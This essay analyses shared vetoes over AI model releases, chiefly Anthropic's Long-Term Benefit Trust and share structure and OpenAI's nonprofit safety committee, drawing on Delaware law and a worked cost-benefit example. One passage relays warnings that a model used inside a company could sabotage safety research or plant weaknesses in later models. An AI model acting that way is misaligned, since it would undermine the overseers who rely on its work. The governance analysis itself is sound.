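# Shared Vetoes over AI Releases: Trusts, Boards and the Lessons of Co-Management

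## What is a shared veto over an AI release, and what makes it binding?

A shared veto over an AI release lets either the developer or an outside body stop a model from being made available to people outside the company. The outside body may be a trust, a nonprofit's board, an expert panel or a government agency, so long as it does not answer to the company's management. Two leading developers have adopted parts of this arrangement. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of its directors, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a safety committee drawn from its nonprofit's board. Older examples of shared authority come from co-management, in which governments share decisions about fish, wildlife and land with the people who use them or hold rights in them.

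The case for such a veto starts with how hard it is for a developer to keep its own safety promises. A developer that expects to build dangerous models can easily promise today to hold them back until they are safe. It has to keep that promise when the model is finished, customers are waiting and a rival may be weeks behind, which is when it has the most to gain from breaking it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. By that definition, a policy that a company can rewrite whenever it likes is a weak commitment, even if the company is sincere.

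In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy under which it would apply stricter safeguards if a model crossed a stated capability level. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research institute GovAI. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one whose safety goals it described as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" (Anthropic, 2026). A board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and an executive questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

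Commercial temptation is only one possible explanation. Anthropic said that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had arrived. The company also argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that this situation had "not yet arisen", though the company thought it likely enough to prepare for. These may be good reasons. Still, the company that made the promise also decided whether to keep it, and a veto would take at least part of that decision away from it.

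*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the general argument that even a company that wants to keep its safety standards cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement, because shareholders will press it to cut corners. Its argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies. On the promise to secure model weights (the files of numbers that make up a model), the average score was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. The low scores are probably due in part to secrecy, since the study's main criticism is that companies do not disclose how they meet their commitments. Securing weights is also a different matter from holding back a release. Still, the results suggest that outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has kept its word.

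### Where a refusal could bite

A body could use a veto at four points in a model's life. If it refuses training, the dangerous capability never exists, but the body has to decide before anyone can test the model. It could next refuse internal use, when the company runs the model in its own research, sometimes for months and sometimes without ever releasing it. Release is the natural point for a veto, because there is a finished model to examine and a date by which to decide. Finally, the body could order the model withdrawn after release. The harm may be evident by then, but customers depend on the product, and if the developer has published the weights, copies will stay in circulation despite the order.

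A veto over release alone does not cover internal use, and that gap is growing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A model that misbehaved inside the company could therefore undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. Anthropic's current policy also sets different deadlines for the two stages. The company publishes a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but for a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. An outside body that relied on the published analysis would learn about a decision only after the company had made it.

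### Veto, appointment and advice

A body with a veto over releases can block a particular model by withholding its agreement. If a body can only appoint or remove directors, it can influence a release only through them, and only if they see the matter as it does. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, made this point about Anthropic's Trust to the Associated Press. The trustees "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors", he said in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), and if they disagree, they must go to the effort of removing the directors. A model could be released long before that process ended.

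Outside advice does not take the decision away from the company. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic will in some cases send its risk reports to external reviewers, who publish their disagreements with the company's reasoning. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, ordinarily make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" about whether to go ahead. A public objection from a respected reviewer may well change their minds, because the company would lose some trust by ignoring it, though how much depends on who is paying attention at the time.

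### What gives a refusal legal force

A binding veto needs a basis in law, and for most American technology companies the starting point is Delaware corporation law, which puts the board of directors in charge. Directors owe the company and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are the duties of someone who manages other people's property. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the two main ones. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the corporation and without self-interest, and the duty of care requires them to make informed decisions. If directors meet both, courts apply the business judgment rule and do not second-guess their decisions, even those that turn out badly. A director elected by an outside body owes the same duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and has no duty to obey that body.

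An outside body that wants more than influence therefore needs a legal basis for its power. The company's charter, its founding document, can provide this because section 141 of the Delaware Code leaves management to the board except where the statute or the charter says otherwise. The charter can create shares that carry a single narrow power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes a Class T stock that carries the right to elect certain directors but no claim on profits and no vote on general matters. In principle, a company could similarly create a share whose holder must consent before it releases a model.

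A second way to make a veto binding is by contract. Since 2024 the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter has expressly allowed a corporation to agree with its stockholders that it will not take specified actions without the consent of named "persons or bodies". The stockholder has the ordinary remedies for breach of contract, but the agreement is unenforceable where it contradicts the charter. The legislature added this clause after a lower court ruled against the veto rights that the banker Ken Moelis held over board decisions at his own investment bank. In January 2026 the state's supreme court restored those rights because the challenge to the 2014 agreement had come too late, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Moelis Founder’s Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court* (2026). The court did not rule on the merits, according to the law firm Akin in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court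 of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute*. The statute therefore clearly permits contractual vetoes, but that court has so far said little about their limits. Damages cannot undo a release, so the holder of such a veto needs a court order beforehand.

Charity law requires a nonprofit to use what it owns, including its control over a company, for its charitable aims, and a state attorney general can go to court if it does not. Legislation is the remaining source of binding force, and the only one that can bind a developer without its agreement. Much AI law gives no one a veto. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report serious incidents, but it "covers reporting, not deployment authority", in the words of *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Where a statute does forbid a release, fiduciary duty reinforces the ban, because directors' duty of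 loyalty bars them from having the company break the law for profit.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, but that status is a different kind of safeguard from a shared veto. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors of such a company must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Ortutay reports that Gadinis uses the 2022 sale of Twitter to show how these duties differ from those of an ordinary corporation's directors. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, they would have breached their duty by rejecting an offer so far above the company's value. Directors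 of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the forum as well as the price.

The first court decision on these directors' duties came in July 2026, in a dispute over a financing that could take two investors from about 25% of a private company to nearly 85%. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the court confirmed the duty to balance and then dismissed the claims. (They are partners at a law firm that also advised Anthropic on its share offering.) The statute protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", and few decisions fail that test. It therefore protects a board from its stockholders about as well when it approves a risky release as when it turns down a profitable one.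 The people at risk from the model cannot sue over how the board balances interests, because the directors owe them no duty. Only stockholders can, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

### Six questions to ask of any veto

Two bodies with the same formal power can differ a great deal in practice. Six questions bring out most of the differences.

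1. What does the veto cover? It may reach release alone or also training, internal use and withdrawal, and it may apply to every model or only to those above some threshold.
2. What is the default outcome, if the two sides cannot agree or the body gives no answer?
3. What does the body know? Anthropic's own staff draft its risk reports, and the company has told investors, Nolan notes, that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline". A body that sees only the developer's evidence can object only to what that evidence reveals.
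4. Who appoints the body, and who pays it? Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. A body with a veto would face the same conflicts with more money at stake.
5. Who can enforce its decision? Somebody must have the right to go to court, and the court must be able to act before the model is out.
6. Who can override it? Anthropic's board can amend the scaling policy after consulting the Trust, and the company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Other overrides include changing the charter or dissolving the body.

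### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a finished model. If it releases the model now, it gains $100 million, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of harm. If it spends a month on repairs first, it gains only $80 million, because a rival takes some of the customers, but the chance of the accident falls to 0.1%.

| | Release now | Repair, then release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's gain | 100 | 80 |
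| Expected harm (chance × 5,000) | 50 | 5 |
| Gain minus expected harm | 50 | 75 |

A developer that looks only at its own gain compares 100 for releasing now with 80 for waiting, so it releases now. A body that also counts the harm compares 50 with 75, so it prefers to wait. With these numbers, the developer would also prefer to wait if it had to pay for more than four ninths, or about 44%, of the harm. A real developer probably would not pay that much for a catastrophe, since a company cannot pay out more than it has. Insurance may not cover the rest either. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

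Two things could reverse the body's preference for waiting. The first is the risk estimate, which will probably come from the developer. If the developer's tests put the chance of an accident at 0.4% instead of 1%, releasing now is worth 80, and the body approves. The second is competition. Waiting costs 20 and removes 45 of expected harm, but if a competitor's equally risky release would cause more than 25 of that 45 anyway, a conscientious body would approve the release. This is the argument from competition again, and a veto over a single developer does not overcome it. Anthropic's policy does at least require its board and the Trust to approve a risk report that relies heavily on this argument.

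Suppose the body has two weeks to respond and says nothing, because its members are divided, busy or waiting for data. If silence counts as approval, the model is released at once and the result is 50. The developer, which gains 20 from an early release, then has some reason to send its evidence late and in an inconvenient form. If silence blocks the release, the developer earns nothing until it has an answer, so it has reason to supply the evidence, make the repair and ask again. The result is then 75, provided the body eventually answers. If it never does, the model is never released and the result is zero, which is worse than the 50 from releasing too early. But if the chance of the accident is above 2%, releasing now does more expected harm than good, so blocking the release is better even if the body never answers.

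## What can Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust block?

The Trust has no general power to block a release. It chooses four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board, and a majority of the board can stop a release. Under the published rules, the trustees can block most decisions only if the directors they chose vote the way the trustees would like. The company's scaling policy also requires the Trust's approval for one kind of risk report. Some press accounts make the Trust sound stronger. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described an opaque body that could fill the board and block important decisions.

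### The design of 2023

Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the company's first investment documents in 2021, then spent two years developing it into the trust announced in 2023. In the announcement, Anthropic explained the need for the trust in terms of externalities, the harms that a deal causes to people who never agreed to it. The general public cannot bargain with an AI company the way customers and suppliers can, so a board that answers only to stockholders has little reason to consider harm to the public. Public benefit status lets directors consider that harm but does not make them answer to the people who suffer it. Anthropic therefore wanted a stockholder with no money at stake and the power to replace directors.

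Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, so its trustees must use its property to serve a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people. That property is the Class T stock, which carries power over board seats. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes it in detail. The Trust's purpose mirrors the company's, so like the company, the trustees must combine the pursuit of profit with the mission and the interests of the people the company affects. A trustee who wanted to stop every risky release, whatever it cost the stockholders, would be departing from the Trust's terms.

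The trust has five voting trustees, who serve one-year terms and may have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board picked the first five after a year-long search. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen their successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive.

The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three, as the company reached time or fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years in any event. It argued that a young company works better with fewer overseers, and that phasing in the trustees' power would leave time to correct mistakes in an untested structure. Investors in the 2023 and later funding rounds received a board seat of their own at the same time.

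The charter also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post about the charter as it stood shortly before the listing, gives two examples: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice gives the trustees time to try to persuade the directors, but the company does not need their consent. Under a separate agreement, the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. This right is broad on paper, but its value depends on whether the five trustees, who are part-time outsiders, know what to ask for.

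If the trustees neglected their purpose, someone would have to sue them to enforce it. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. The Trust exists to restrain these same parties, so they have much more reason to sue trustees for being too strict than for being too lenient.

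From the beginning, Anthropic said it did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders have an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the 2026 prospectus states more bluntly that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The 2023 announcement gives whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of a decision for the board rather than the Trust.

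### Three years of appointments

The trustees took almost three years to fill a majority of the board. They appointed Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, in 2024, and later Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft chief financial officer and White House official, was probably their third appointee. Anthropic's announcement did not say who had appointed him, so loops inferred it by elimination. In April 2026 the trustees added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority.

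They could probably have moved faster. One of the charter's milestones required the board to find that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, and the company had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. The delay may have mattered, because the Trust's appointees were not yet a majority of the board when Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026.

The majority then lasted less than six weeks. Kreps resigned on May 22, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors from the Trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president and his sister; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Under the charter in force before the listing, a chief executive who was a director and had no conflict of interest had an extra vote to break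 a tie. For at least five months, Dario Amodei could therefore have won any such vote if the other two backed him, even if all three of the Trust's directors opposed him. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat, although the Kreps case suggests that finding a suitable director without conflicts is hard.

Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains; he runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation. Two of the others, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left in January 2026, when the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court (Anthropic (2026)). Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July, and Anthropic introduced him as a member of a body that "works to hold Anthropic to its mission". In August Cuéllar left to become the company's first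 chief global affairs officer (Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Stubbs joined in October. The fourth current trustee, Richard Fontaine, heads a national security think tank, and the fifth seat was vacant in late October.

Cuéllar's move shows a limit to the rule on financial interests. Trustees may not hold a stake in Anthropic while they serve, but the company can hire them afterwards, and he went from trustee to executive in about seven months. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. Still, a trustee who might want such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with management. A waiting period between the two roles would be an obvious remedy.

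### Seats and shares at the listing

On November 18, 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, with trading on the Nasdaq expected to begin the next day. The company itself was selling about 956 million shares, worth roughly $79 billion before fees. A sale this large would normally give the new owners a large share of the votes, and the founders had few of their own. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company. Anthropic therefore asked its existing shareholders to approve a special share that would give the seven co-founders control of most corporate votes, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had reported.

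Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General votes, one per share, capped at 49.9% of the total | Yes |
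| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Trust (a single share) | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Trust's power to choose four directors is separate from the founders' 50.1% vote. The founders cannot use their Class F share to vote on the Trust's directors, and the Trust has no say when stockholders vote on a general proposal. The founders choose the other three directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that buyers of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Issuing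 more shares does not dilute the founders' vote, and they keep it even if they give away nearly all of their own stock. Public investors matter only if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, in which case its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

A fund that wanted Anthropic to release models faster could buy many Class A shares and still be unable to elect a single director, which helps protect a veto from outside stockholders. Any pressure from them now has to come through the founders, who share a mission with the Trust but also run the business.

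According to a TechCrunch report relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news item, the most complicated rule applies to one of the Trust's four directors, who has a "designated" seat. If the trustees name someone to that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the change and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, presumably through their Class E shares.

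If only one seat works this way, as the report suggests, that seat decides who has a majority, because the Trust fills three seats freely and the founders fill three. When the trustees and the committee disagree about the seventh, the staff decide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, reaches much the same conclusion, that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

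Anthropic's nominating committee is not independent of management. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that a single holder or group controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board. The company is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. As a result of the Trust's power, a founder can therefore help contest its choices. By contrast, the Trust fills the seats of both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell.

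Suppose the chief executive wants to release a model, the trustees think it too dangerous, and the board takes up the question. If all seven seats are full and the Trust's four directors agree with the trustees, the board votes 4 to 3 against the release. If one of the four sides with management, the board approves it 4 to 3. The trustees can then try to replace that director. They need nobody's permission to do this for three of the four seats. Voting for a release is not misconduct, so removing the director in the designated seat would be without cause, and the nominating committee could force a staff vote on the removal. The model could easily be released while the staff were still deciding.

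Employees' votes in such a case are hard to predict. Many of them joined a company that advertises its concern for safety, and they know its models better than most trustees do. But their jobs, and in many cases their savings, depend on the company's success. Because they would be voting on a director, the result would show their confidence in that person at least as much as their opinion of the model.

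### When the founders leave

The Class T share has no expiry date, but the Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. The general vote then presumably passes to the Class A holders, who would fill the three seats that the founders fill now.

The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year. Companies once adopted such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, as KSL notes, though most large American companies have since moved to annual elections. A buyer with a majority of Anthropic's voting shares would need more than one annual election to win all the seats open to it, and even then would hold only three of the seven.

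Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. No other holder would then have a comparable block of votes, which supports this conclusion. At present, the trustees share power with founders who chose the original trustees and still advise on new ones. Without those founders, four or five part-time trustees who appoint their own successors would be the main authority over one of the world's most valuable companies, a role in which they would be untested.

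Anthropic has also planned for the Trust losing its Class T stock. If someone with no duty to the mission acquired the stock, directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to KSL. Directors would therefore still have to balance interests, though that duty alone would seldom stop a risky release.

### The Trust's part in the Responsible Scaling Policy

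The scaling policy is the only published rule that gives the trustees a formal say about particular models. Since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, both the board and the Trust have had to approve any risk report that relies heavily on the argument from competition, also called a marginal-risk argument. The requirement remains in the current version, 3.4.

This argument deserves to be singled out because it is often plausible and a developer losing ground to rivals can almost always make it. It also depends on a forecast of what other companies will do, which the developer cannot check by testing its own model. An outside body with no money at stake is well placed to ask whether the developer is making that forecast honestly.

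Version 3.2 let the Trust request an external review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers. *The Filing*, a blog post about Anthropic's confidential application to go public in June 2026, mentions these powers along with regular safety briefings from the company. The review powers may turn out to be more useful than the approval power, because without them the trustees would be judging a case that the company's own staff had prepared. Reviewers they trust can tell them whether the evidence is sound before they or the directors take a position. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as a commitment to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with almost as much access as employees, who could also inform the trustees.

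If the trustees refused to approve a report, the policy would not allow the company to rely on it, but the release might still go ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could add safeguards, write a new report that relied less on competitors' actions, and proceed without needing the Trust's approval. If the safeguards were real, the refusal would have made the model safer. But the company might change only the report's argument. The staff who draft the report are the first to judge whether it relies "heavily" on competitors' actions, and therefore whether it needs the Trust's approval.

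The board could also change the policy, since it only has to consult the trustees first. In an emergency, it could remove the approval requirement and let the release go ahead. The trustees would have no obvious way to enforce the policy, because it is not part of the charter and no one has shown that it is a contract.

The trustees' best protection against such an amendment is the directors they have appointed. The amendment needs a majority of the board, so four directors who supported the trustees could defeat it, and the refusal would stand. With three directors from the Trust, three others and a casting vote for the chief executive, as in the months after May 2026, the amendment could pass. The approval power therefore works as a veto only if the Trust has filled its seats and its directors are willing to defend that power.

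### Who can amend or dissolve the Trust

Anthropic wanted a Trust that investors could not easily undo, but that Anthropic could repair if the experiment went wrong. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make an amendment that materially alters the Trust or its rights.

The trustees and the stockholders ordinarily change the arrangement by agreement, and the listing may have made this simpler. If the stockholders' side needs only a bare majority of general votes, the founders now hold enough votes to change the arrangement with the trustees, without any other investor's support.

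The trustees and directors could also agree on an amendment, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees would have been making agreements with directors they had mostly chosen. This route is presumably closed now.

Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said that the required majority would rise as the Trust's power grew. It did not publish the figures at first. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, reports them as 75% and, at a later stage, 85%, based on a copy of the charter obtained from the State of Delaware.

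These figures date from before the listing, when Anthropic had no Class F share, and may no longer apply. If they still apply, and the Class F share counts in the vote, the Class A holders could not reach either threshold without the founders, because they have only 49.9% of the votes between them. The founders have 50.1%, so they would need half of the Class A vote to reach 75% and about 70% of it to reach 85%. According to Lichtenberg, they also own roughly 240 million Class A shares each, which would count towards the total.

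On these assumptions, the founders' Class F share protects the Trust from outside investors, who could never override it alone. The share also makes it easier for the founders to override the Trust than if every vote came from an ordinary share, though they would still have to persuade a large part of the other stockholders to publicly weaken the company's best-known safeguard. The Trust would be most secure once the Class F share disappeared, because an override would then need 75% or 85% of the Class A vote itself, which is hard to assemble in a widely held company.

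The accounts of how stockholders could override the Trust do not fully agree. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement, the charter and the other main agreements all used the same amendment process. However, loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that would let other stockholders override the Trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares, but only with the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes, so loops inferred that any power to dismantle the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Anthropic may have moved the override provision when it amended the charter, or the two accounts may describe different parts of the same arrangement.

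### The case that the Trust is weak

Long before the listing, people who follow the company suspected that the Trust was powerless. Acting against people with enormous sums at stake is already very hard, and they worried that a few clauses in an unpublished agreement could make it impossible in practice. They did not accuse the Trust's designers of bad faith. A low supermajority threshold would be enough, especially if a handful of large investors could reach it together. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found nothing alarming in the charter and called this a "small positive update", but concluded that every earlier concern still stood in some form.

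The suspicion was hard to settle because, before the prospectus appeared, the trust agreement was private, and so was a voting agreement to which the Trust seemed to be a party. loops noted that the voting agreement might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways, and argued that Anthropic should publish both documents because the public has an interest in who governs increasingly capable models. The argument is strong because Anthropic presents the Trust as a reason to believe its promises, and outsiders can fully accept that reason only if they can read the terms. The listing did disclose a good deal, including the founders' control, the employees' votes and the plan for the founders' departure.

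Anthropic and its lawyers have answers to some of these criticisms. The company called the Trust an experiment from the start and said it was not ready to recommend it to others. It argued that structures like this are rarely right at the first attempt, and that the failsafe allows for correction while the rising thresholds make it harder to abuse. Morley and colleagues add that stockholders also need some protection from the trustees, because people who choose their own successors, answer to no beneficiaries and have no money at stake could drift from the purpose they were appointed to serve.

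Other legal scholars share that concern. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that calls it the "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to independent directors who would appoint their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. The scholars worry that such guardians could harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. At an AI company, trustees might delay a careful developer for so long that a careless one takes its place. If this is the main danger, a stockholder override is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't protect against trustees who are too passive. The record so far gives more reason to worry about passivity, since seats were left empty for months and a majority took nearly three years to fill.

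The Trust may also lack expertise in AI safety. In 2023 its trustees included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. The four trustees in late October 2026 came from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Economists and physicists can weigh evidence about risk, and people with long public careers may find it easier to stand up to a chief executive. But if the company's staff told them that a model's safety tests were adequate, they would need somebody else's help to check.

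## What can OpenAI's nonprofit and its safety committee block?

OpenAI's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a particular model, which Anthropic's Trust cannot do. The committee is part of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, which also chooses every director of the company. These are strong formal powers, but it is unclear whether the committee counts as an outside body, because most of its known members also sit on the company's board and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff.

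### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to help it expand. In December 2024 it proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. The business would have run itself as a public benefit corporation, while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court. After a year of review they accepted a different one, which OpenAI completed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, which became a public benefit corporation named OpenAI Group.

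Two documents contain the terms, and their main commitments match. One is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between that office and the nonprofit. The other is Delaware's statement of no objection, which the Delaware Department of Justice summarises in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The nonprofit controls the company through a special class of shares called Class N. As long as it holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the stated mission, sell the business or issue more Class N shares. It also needs that approval to create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for acquisitions. Only the nonprofit's own board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

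Other stockholders can push back in one way. A two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had criticised the original plan. Such a vote would be hard to win. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit's ordinary stake at the time of the restructuring was 26%, Microsoft's was roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit votes against the removal, about 90% of the other stockholders' votes are needed to reach two thirds, so they cannot succeed without Microsoft. The nonprofit would then appoint the replacement. A safety committee member removed from the company's board this way would still be on the nonprofit's board, and so could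 stay on the committee.

### The mission-only rule

OpenAI's directors usually balance several interests, but under its charter they may consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues". That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that is better than people at most work) benefits all of humanity. In the earlier worked example, they would have to ignore the $20 million that the developer loses by waiting a month. This duty is stricter than the one Anthropic's directors have.

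Under the rule, a director could still count revenue as a means to the mission if they sincerely believed that humanity will do better if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that staying ahead takes revenue. The attorneys general did obtain one counterweight to this argument by requiring the company to publish the OpenAI Charter as its principles for carrying out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but noted that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it is not.

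The mission is also open to interpretation. Fortune (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings and found that the word "safely" no longer appeared. Alnoor Ebrahim of Tufts University argued that, without an explicit reference to safety, "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". OpenAI's website still describes safety as part of its mission. Delaware's attorney general also says the mission includes safe development, which would matter if a court had to decide what the mission means.

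### The committee's powers, clause by clause

The California agreement sets out the committee's powers in three clauses. Clause 9 tasks it with overseeing the company's safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment", wording from a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board. The clause also requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.

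The word "development" suggests that the committee's approval may extend to training and internal use as well as release. But the clause does not list the actions that need approval. It describes the right as "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and outsiders could not observe that practice.

Clause 11 gives the committee its veto. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the model is within the applicable risk thresholds. OpenAI sets these thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is safe to release. Without this clause, the company could answer an objection by pointing out that the model had met the framework's requirements. The clause also lets the committee act on a danger that OpenAI did not foresee when it wrote the framework.

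The two clauses imply different outcomes when the committee does not act. If the company needs the committee's approval, a release has to wait, but if the committee only has the power to halt releases, the model can go out. The contract presumably specifies which rule applies, but OpenAI has not published it.

Clause 10 covers the committee chair's access to information. The chair must be a director of the nonprofit but not of the company. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything else it is given about safety. He is therefore entitled only to what managers tell the board, which may be much less than they know.

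The nonprofit as a whole has a broader right. Clause 13 requires the company to give it free access to the research, models and employees it reasonably needs for its mission, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Anthropic can refuse some of its trustees' requests, so the nonprofit's right is better than theirs, though both are useful only to people who know what to ask for.

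The nonprofit's board has the most obvious way to override the committee, since it created the committee and can presumably change its powers or members. The board must tell California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period. The nonprofit and the company can also amend their contract, and need only send the attorney general the new version promptly afterward. Abolishing the committee or moving it to the company would break the agreement.

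### What the attorneys general can do

People at risk from a model cannot sue OpenAI's directors, but an attorney general can go to court on the public's behalf because a nonprofit controls the company. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of its nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

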